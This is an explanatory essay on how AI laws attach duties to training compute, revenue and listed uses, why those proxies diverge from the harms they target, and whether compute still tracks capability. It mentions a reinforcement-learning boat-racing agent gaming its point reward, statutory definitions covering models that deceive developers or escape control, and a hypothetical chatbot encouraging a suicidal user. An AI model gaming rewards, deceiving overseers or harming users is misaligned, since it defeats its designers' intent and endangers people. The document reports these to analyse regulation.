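# The gap between what AI laws attach to and the effects they are meant to shape

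## What do AI laws attach to, and what are they meant to change?

AI laws are statutes and regulations that place duties on the people and companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers systems ranging from software that marks exams to the largest language models. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover only the most advanced models. These are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act).

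Legislators pass AI laws to prevent effects such as deaths and cyberattacks, or to bring about effects such as fairer hiring decisions. Such an effect is the law's target outcome. But a company has to know whether a duty binds it before anything has gone wrong, so the duties attach to a feature that people can identify beforehand, called the law's trigger. The AI Act and the state laws rely mainly on three triggers: how much computation went into training a model, how much revenue its developer earns, and whether a system's intended use appears on an official list.

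### Models, the companies that train them, and products

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total number of operations used to make a model is its training compute.

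A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. Training a model with 700 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (7 × 10^11) × (1.9 × 10^13), or about 8 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP). One chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need about eleven weeks.

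Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, which is roughly two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token reply from the same model therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, and the model would have to write nearly 60 billion such replies before its inference compute matched its training compute. None of the four laws counts the compute customers use to run a finished model toward its threshold. Training compute and inference compute are both different from capability, which is what a model can do when someone tests it.

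Often one company trains a general AI model and another, downstream, adapts it or builds it into a product such as a hiring tool or tutoring app, often without holding a copy of the weights. Most of the legal duties for advanced models fall on the upstream firms that train them. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that under New York's law, a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on other firms' models is not a frontier developer. Similarly, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases.

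### Compute lines in Europe and the United States

In Europe, the legal test for the strictest model rules is capability, and training compute serves as evidence of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission describes as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models so far. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission estimates costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

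The threshold is meant to address systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Systemic risk is the kind specific to high-impact capabilities. It has a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale. This definition is broad and doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. However, Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

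Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language to identify general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk is under review.

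The American states set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and gave it a different legal role. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, notes that the threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In the state laws, compute defines a frontier model rather than just providing evidence of its capability, and there is no counterpart to the Commission's power to cover a dangerous model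 that falls below the threshold.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. All three laws aim at catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definitions exclude information that a person could find in much the same form elsewhere.

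Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, which include catastrophic harm that has occurred, deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in Illinois. The final text of New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also allows 72 hours.

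From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the line that determines which developers the state's AI law covers. It must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify that. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

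### Revenue and listed uses

The revenue threshold applies only to developers that already meet the compute threshold. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York adopted this threshold in its March 2026 amendment, replacing a test based on spending on computation.

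These large developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The state laws therefore address capability only once a company has crossed both numerical thresholds, and the company sets the capability thresholds itself.

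The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Civil penalties run up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. New York originally set its penalties ten times higher, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main penalty clause in all three statutes covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

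The AI Act's list of high-risk uses applies regardless of a model's size or a company's revenue. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a plain-language edition of the list, sets out eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A simple scoring program can be high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the listed uses.

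These rules are meant to reduce harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Commission explains the specific concerns behind individual entries on the list. Its *Education and vocational training*, for example, says that software which decides admissions may shape a person's whole working life and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Systems on the list will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported.

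| Trigger | Law | Target outcome | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Systemic risk: large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In application since 2 August 2025; threshold under review |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Transparency report, incident reports | California since 1 January 2026; New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 |
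| Revenue above $500 million, for developers already over 10^26 FLOP | The same three state laws | The same catastrophic risk | Safety framework, published risk assessments, internal-use summaries; yearly audit in Illinois | As above, except that the Illinois framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Use on the high-risk list | EU AI Act, Annex III | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |

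### A companion chatbot under the four rules

Suppose a company that earns $300 million a year trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount in the calculation above. It sells the model as a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend or partner in conversations that last months. The app is available in the EU and in all three states.

In Europe, the model is at eight times the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, in addition to the documentation that every general-purpose provider must produce. The company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must make that case itself. All of these rules still apply if the company builds the model into a product such as an app.

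In California, New York and Illinois, the same model reaches only four-fifths of the compute threshold, so it is not a frontier model, the company is not a frontier developer, and its revenue is irrelevant. If the company used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would cross the threshold. The company would then have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but with revenue of $300 million it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit.

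The AI Act's high-risk list has no entry for companionship. The nearest entry is emotion recognition, listed under biometrics. It covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so on an ordinary reading it excludes a chatbot that works only from typed text. A chatbot that inferred sadness from the user's tone of voice might well be covered, though its maker would have until December 2027 to comply.

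Other law may still apply to the company. Ordinary liability and consumer protection rules do not depend on any of these triggers, and by October 2025 some state legislatures were considering separate bills on companion chatbots, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted. But the triggers in the table do not separate harmful chatbots from helpful ones. Suppose the company has two versions of its chatbot, one that steers a suicidal user toward help and one that encourages the user's plan. Both took the same computation to train, have the same intended use, and belong to a company with the same revenue, so each trigger applies to both or to neither. A single user's death would also fall far short of what the states mean by catastrophic risk. A regulator could therefore classify the chatbot correctly under all four rules without learning whether it had hurt anyone. It remains an open question how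 often the products and companies that meet these triggers are the ones that cause harm.

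## Why do laws regulate stand-ins, and could better drafting make them fit?

Most laws regulate something other than the harm that prompted them. Legislators want to prevent collisions, but traffic law requires drivers to stop at red lights even when the road is empty. Running a red light is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the dangerous driving that matters but is hard to measure. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser collect examples from across American law in *Regulation by generalization* (2007). Company insiders may not buy and then sell their firm's shares within six months, because such trades often, but not always, exploit inside information. Travelers must report cash above $10,000 at the border, because people carrying that much are more likely than others to be laundering money or dealing drugs. Schauer and Zeckhauser conclude that law usually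 regulates indirectly, so the triggers in AI laws are not unusual.

Proxies let a company know in advance whether a rule will apply to it, since it can estimate how many operations a training run will use but not how many people the finished model will harm. Proxies are also easy to check. A police officer can read a radar gun without proving that anyone was in danger. With a numerical threshold, two companies in the same position also get the same result, even if different officials handle their files.

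Removing a proxy from a statute often just moves it somewhere less visible. In Florida, anyone who possesses more than 28 grams of cocaine is guilty of trafficking, even without evidence of a sale. Illinois requires prosecutors to prove an intent to sell, but its courts let jurors infer that intent from a large quantity. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that both states rely on the same inference, but only Florida publishes it in advance.

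The US Supreme Court once tried to stop legislators from using imprecise categories. The University of Connecticut charged out-of-state students more than three times the local tuition. If students had an address outside the state in the year before enrolling, it classed them as out-of-state for their whole degree. In 1973 the Court struck the rule down because it gave students who had really moved to Connecticut no chance to prove it. The Court abandoned that approach within two years, because nearly every statute covers some people it doesn't need to cover to achieve its purpose.

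### Rules as generalizations

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) summarizes the account of rules in his book *Playing by the Rules*, published the same year. He treats a rule as a generalization with a purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, generalizes about age and responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it covers people its purpose does not require it to cover, such as a careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it misses people it should cover given that purpose, such as a reckless adult.

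The generalization becomes a rule only if officials follow it even where it fits badly, which Schauer calls entrenchment. If a police officer could ignore the age limit whenever a young driver seemed responsible, the limit would only be a rule of thumb. Schauer compares an officer who must ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The first officer measures speeds and has no power to decide which speed is unlawful or whom to excuse, while the second has to weigh the road, the weather and the driver. Real instructions fall between these extremes, and choosing among them is partly a choice about who decides. Schauer thinks people often overstate certainty as a reason for having rules, and puts more weight on how rules allocate power.

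On this account, a rule is not defective just because it covers too much or too little. Judith Wagner DeCew explains in a review of the book that a counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

The American compute line is final, whereas the European one is only a presumption. European regulators can therefore correct errors in both directions, by exempting a model above the line or covering one below it, but a developer below the line can't be sure of staying outside the rules. Schauer notes that people tend to react differently to the two kinds of correction. Few people object when an official lets a guide dog into a restaurant despite a sign that bans dogs, but using the same sign to keep out bears and pigs looks more like making new law.

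A second difficulty comes from the words of a rule. In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He argued that it has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells the reply from another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, who imagined a group of patriots wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in everyday speech, but it's far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for.

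Compute thresholds mostly have Fuller's problem. People can dispute which operations to count, but a figure such as 10^26 leaves little doubt about which side of the line most models fall on. A model can still fall on the wrong side, given the law's purpose. More precise drafting reduces the number of doubtful cases but doesn't correct this error. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can go wrong in a situation nobody imagined when drafting it.

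### Governance misspecification

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, defines governance misspecification as what happens when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The idea comes from technical research on AI safety. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, which they assumed were a good proxy for racing well. The program never finished the race. It drove in tight circles, crashing into other boats and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, because this earned more points.

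Safety researchers distinguish what designers want (the ideal specification), what they build in (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). The legal counterparts are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it. A rule becomes misspecified when its effects no longer serve its purpose, which takes more than a few errors. The institute accepts that a 55 mph limit is often better than an instruction to drive safely, because the gains from a simple rule can outweigh its errors.

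One of the institute's main cases is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Analog tape copies got worse with each generation, but digital equipment could make thousands of near-perfect copies, even from other copies. Record companies and equipment makers had fought for years over whether home taping was legal. Congress settled the dispute by allowing it but requiring makers of digital recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Legislators assumed that digital audio tape would soon be in every home.

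The duties applied to any "digital audio recording device", a term whose definition depended on several others. Roughly, the primary purpose of the device's recording function had to be copying "digital musical recordings". These were physical objects that held only sounds and material incidental to the sounds, and the Act expressly excluded objects that held computer programs, as a computer's hard drive does.

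In 1998 the record industry's trade association sued to stop sales of the Rio, a portable player that copied MP3 files from a personal computer. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, ruled for a federal appeals court that the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover the Rio, because it copied music from a hard drive and a hard drive was not a digital musical recording. Any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer first, which left the law with little to govern less than seven years after Congress passed it.

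The institute blames Congress's overconfidence in betting on one technology and writing its definitions too tightly around it. But Congress had thought about computers and left them out. A lower court had warned that exempting hard drives would "effectively eviscerate" the Act. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". The Senate's report on the bill had listed the kinds of disc and tape that the definition covered, and stated that a typical personal computer would fall outside the Act. Congress probably failed to foresee how much music would soon pass through computers.

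People also disagree about what the Act was for. The institute, citing a Senate report, says the aim was to prevent serial copying, which the Act clearly failed to do. O'Scannlain thought the main purpose was to protect people's right to copy music for private use, and the Rio served that purpose well. Whether a proxy has failed depends on which purpose we judge it by, so the same dispute will arise over AI laws with several broad aims.

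The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a simpler case. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union was planning the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which would send a missile onto an orbital path and bring it down on a target before it had completed a full circle. On the institute's reading, the system did not break the treaty, because an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once. But it allowed the Soviet Union to strike from space while evading the American early warning system.

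The United States then extended its warning system until it could detect and track the missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles explicitly. Here the trigger was very close to what people feared, a nuclear weapon arriving from space, and the gap came from two words. Better drafting closed the gap, although twelve years passed before both sides agreed on the wording.

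Poor definitions can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but it defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and pass another with a more detailed definition.

### Regulatory mismatch

A well-worded rule can still fail because its makers chose the wrong tool for the problem. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls this regulatory mismatch and traces the idea to a 1982 book by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, says a mismatch exists when a regime's objective or impact fails to remedy the risk at issue. The brief distinguishes this from value conflict, in which two goals of regulation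 obstruct each other. For example, testing an algorithm for racial bias requires data about race that privacy rules discourage agencies from collecting.

Guha and colleagues' leading example of mismatch is biological weapons. Suppose a government restricts large open language models to keep people from making pathogens. A determined group could turn to smaller or proprietary models, and would still need laboratories and materials. Guha and colleagues note that some laboratories remain outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, and may be willing to synthesize influenza strains. Inspecting those laboratories might prevent more harm than restricting models. They also argue that language models added little to what Wikipedia already offered. That comparison used models now several generations old, so it no longer settles how much help a model gives, but the point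 about laboratories does not depend on it.

Mismatch can also arise later, from how people comply. American employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the majority group's. Many companies use this guideline to test whether an algorithm is fair. According to Guha and colleagues, developers commonly meet it by removing any information that correlates strongly with race or sex. If that information was also the best predictor of job performance, the algorithm passes the test but makes worse decisions, which may be no fairer.

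Misspecification and mismatch overlap, but they suggest different fixes. Nevada could keep its plan to regulate driverless cars and define them better. A government worried about biological weapons may find that no definition of a large language model is adequate, because part of the problem lies in laboratories.

### Four sources of a lasting gap

A stronger claim is that for general-purpose AI the mismatch is structural, meaning that the gap between trigger and target outcome returns however carefully legislators redraft the trigger. The historical cases and the arguments about AI suggest four possible sources of such a gap: distance, drift, response and dispersion. These can operate together.

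A law's trigger is distant from the outcome when several causes lie between them. Training compute, for example, is a trigger that affects what a model can do. Capability then affects how much people misuse the model, but so do access, safeguards and motives. The damage from misuse also depends on the victims' defenses. Training compute doesn't measure any of these other causes.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the connection can fade. Take a large group of models and give each a score for training compute, capability, misuse and harm. Suppose the correlation between compute and capability is 0.8, between capability and misuse 0.6, and between misuse and harm 0.5. These numbers are invented, and a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. If all the scores are on a standard scale, then:

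- capability = 0.8 × compute + other causes
- misuse = 0.6 × capability + other causes
- harm = 0.5 × misuse + other causes

Substituting each line into the next gives harm = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × compute + other causes, so the correlation between compute and harm is 0.24. The share of variation that one variable explains in another is the square of their correlation, so compute explains 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8 percent, of the variation in harm, even though each link is fairly strong.

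If regulators could measure capability perfectly and attach duties to it, the trigger's correlation with harm in the same chain would rise to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the trigger would explain 9 percent of the variation in harm. A trigger attached to misuse would explain 25 percent. Improving the compute measure affects only the first link, so most of the gap in this example would remain however much regulators refined the threshold.

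The result depends on assumptions that may well be false. The calculation assumes that every relationship is linear and that each step depends only on the one before it and on causes unrelated to compute. But companies that train the largest models often have the most users, which would link compute to harm in a second way and strengthen the correlation. The same companies may also spend more on safeguards, which would weaken it. The correlation will also be weaker among models just above a threshold than across the whole market, because their compute varies little.

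Thresholds in the harm itself matter even more. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are above the compute line, and that only the most capable models can contribute to a catastrophe. Two of the 20 do, and none of the other 980. The trigger covers every dangerous model, yet the correlation between being above the line and causing a catastrophe is only about 0.31, so the trigger explains just under 10 percent of the variation. A weakly correlated trigger can therefore still cover every dangerous model, provided that legislators can accept 18 false alarms. Judging a trigger requires looking at the cases it misses as well as the correlation.

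A stand-in can be several steps removed from the harm and still produce few errors if each link is very strong. Schauer and Zeckhauser discuss an old New York law against selling magazines without their covers. Shops could get refunds for unsold copies by returning only the covers, so a coverless magazine on sale usually meant fraud. Suppose that 99 percent of such sales are fraudulent, and that courts convict only when they are 99 percent sure that a sale took place. The chance that a convicted seller committed no fraud is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 percent. The errors from the two steps add up, but Schauer and Zeckhauser see no reason to treat them differently from the errors that courts already accept from eyewitnesses. If the evidence shows that the links between compute and harm are weak, that weakness would be the problem with regulating compute, rather than the number of links.

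Drift means that technology changes the relation between trigger and outcome after the law is in place. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a close precedent for compute thresholds. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The rules defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold was 195 in 1991. The government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 level.

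Raising the number dealt with the spread of faster machines but not with clustering. The rule measured machines one at a time, and by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006. According to the institute, for nearly seven years the controls had no significant relation to their purpose.

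The institute expects fixed compute thresholds for AI to become both too broad and too narrow over time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold, including those whose models pose little danger. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so some capable models fall below it. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, because raising it exempts more of the capable models and lowering it covers more of the harmless ones.

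Response happens when people subject to a law change their behavior because of where it draws the line. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Soviet missile system and the chips that Nvidia slowed down to fit under American export limits are both examples. Unlike drift, response depends on people knowing what the law says. It isn't always a failure. Guha and colleagues observe that a company may avoid a threshold by avoiding risky systems, which is what the regulator wanted.

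Dispersion means that an outcome has no single source on which a law could impose a duty. Guha and colleagues discuss this problem for the environmental effects of AI. A government could tax the computing that models use, but a general carbon tax would suit the purpose better, because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a data center or a steel mill. Job losses may be similar. If thousands of employers, using many different models, each hire slightly fewer people, no one model or company accounts for the result, so even a law that identified every model perfectly would not identify the cause.

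### The case for better drafting

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes most of the failures it describes to incautious drafting or unforeseen technological developments, rather than to anything structural. On this view, the four sources are ordinary hazards of lawmaking, and legislators can reduce each of them. The treaty and the Nevada law support this view, since new wording solved the problem in each. The institute proposes several remedies, and some AI laws already use them.

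The simplest remedy is to avoid proxies where possible. The institute's example is the Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, which forbids contracts in restraint of trade without listing particular practices. But courts have since added proxies because they needed something easier to prove. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that price fixing, for example, is now illegal in itself, even where it does not restrain trade.

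Legislators can also write the purpose into the law and instruct courts to interpret the rest of it in that light. The institute admits that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work, and the Rio case suggests that they have a limit. The lower court had appealed to the spirit and purpose of the Act, and O'Scannlain answered that the wording was clear and that the purpose favored the Rio anyway. A clause that firmly declared an intention to stop serial copying might have changed that answer, but only if Congress had first decided how much copying to permit.

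Regular review and quick revision are more promising for compute thresholds. California's yearly review and the European review of the compute threshold are attempts at this. The institute warns that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality, though experts still recommend reviews that are done properly. American rulemaking is also slow, because agencies usually have to invite comments and then wait 30 days before a rule takes effect. They can move faster when they want to, as in October 2023, when the Commerce Department waived the wait for a revised rule on chip exports and the rule took effect less than a week after it was announced.

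The institute also comes close to the structural view, because it expects any well-specified rule with a compute threshold to become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect. The two sides therefore agree that this trigger will drift, but disagree about whether repairs can keep up. A gap that opens every year is in a sense structural, but it does little harm if regulators close it within a week, whereas one that stays open for seven years, as with the supercomputers, defeats the law for most of that time. Quick repair also addresses only some causes of the gap. A regulator can update a number as technology changes, or close a loophole that companies have found. But updating a number can't make a trigger based on the model account for the victims' defenses, or identify a single source for an effect that has thousands.

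### Three tests of the structural claim

The disagreement is partly empirical, and three questions about the evidence can help settle it. The first is whether redrafting the same trigger removes the gap. Nevada continued to regulate autonomous vehicles but changed the definition so that it no longer covered ordinary cars. Drafting would also be the problem with compute thresholds if a different number, or a better way of counting operations, made them pick out the dangerous models. But if each new number excluded harmless models only by excluding dangerous ones too, the problem would be the weak relationship between compute and harm.

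It also matters whether the gap reopens after an update, and how soon. One reopening proves little, because the update may have been poor. Six increases in nine years, as with the supercomputers, are stronger evidence that the measure itself was losing its connection to the rule's purpose. A trigger that needs replacing every ten years is also much less of a problem than one that needs it every six months.

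Whether combining triggers helps depends on whether they miss the same harmful cases. Suppose, again for illustration, that a compute line and a list of uses each miss 30 percent of harmful cases. If their misses are unrelated, a law that applies when either trigger is met will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If they miss the same cases, the law will still miss 30 percent. A law that requires both triggers will catch only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of harmful cases if the misses are unrelated. California, New York and Illinois require both a compute and a revenue trigger for their heaviest duties. Unrelated errors would favor laws that use several triggers as alternatives. But if compute, revenue and listed uses all fail because none of them reflects what people do with a model after its release, combining them differently will not close the gap.

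## Does training compute track what a model can do?

Training compute is the first link in the chain that leads to harm, so a compute threshold works only if models trained with more compute can generally do more. In 2024 the evidence for this looked strong enough to base laws on. Since then, developers have made models much more capable with methods that add little or no training compute. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year fall below the American compute threshold.

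### The argument in 2024

The fullest defense of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It starts from scaling laws, patterns researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and people can do more damage with more capable models. None of these links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy for risk".

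They preferred compute anyway, largely for practical reasons. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can't test capabilities until the model exists or count users until after release. The cloud firm that rents out the chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. By their estimate, a final training run of 10^25 operations took about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 took about $70 million, so a high enough threshold would spare academics and small firms.

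Heim and Koessler also thought compute was hard to game. A developer can adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else, but using less compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model.

They proposed using the threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models worth a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needed. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. Flagging a safe model does little harm, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody will examine that model.

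Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a filter and don't have to measure risk precisely. They agreed that compute could become a worse proxy, for instance if pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, came to matter less. But they expected any such change to be gradual.

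The change may already have begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It finds that the best score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers make these models mainly by adding a further stage of training after pretraining.

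### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Companies usually keep such numbers secret. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in sharing them but thought the issue important enough to justify it.

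He concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He called compute an important foundation of AI development, but argued that policymakers should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. He added that an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face fell outside the law because of the 10^26 threshold.

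The statement gives no total for any model and doesn't name the models below the threshold. It also doesn't explain how compute was counted, such as whether the total includes compute used to generate training data or to train other models that helped. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, as California's count does.

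In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from prices and chip supplies, points out that "most" allows exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. If so, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses the tier just below. The state laws would not require a transparency report for those smaller models, even though Anthropic's larger ones make it a frontier developer.

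Nesov had estimated the first training run of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and is now considering a figure about four times lower. An error of that size matters when the legal threshold lies between the two estimates. It shows how little the public can tell about training compute without records of chip use. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute, because they had in mind cloud providers, which have such records.

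McCandlish's statement is the best available evidence on these models' training compute, though it also makes Anthropic look good, since using less compute than people expect is a sign of skill. But he used it to argue for a stricter rule that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so it is hard to dismiss as a plea for lighter regulation.

### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If, for illustration, efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold would have to fall roughly tenfold every two years to keep covering that capability.

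The pace may also be increasing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted the details of what caused the speedup, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from algorithms.

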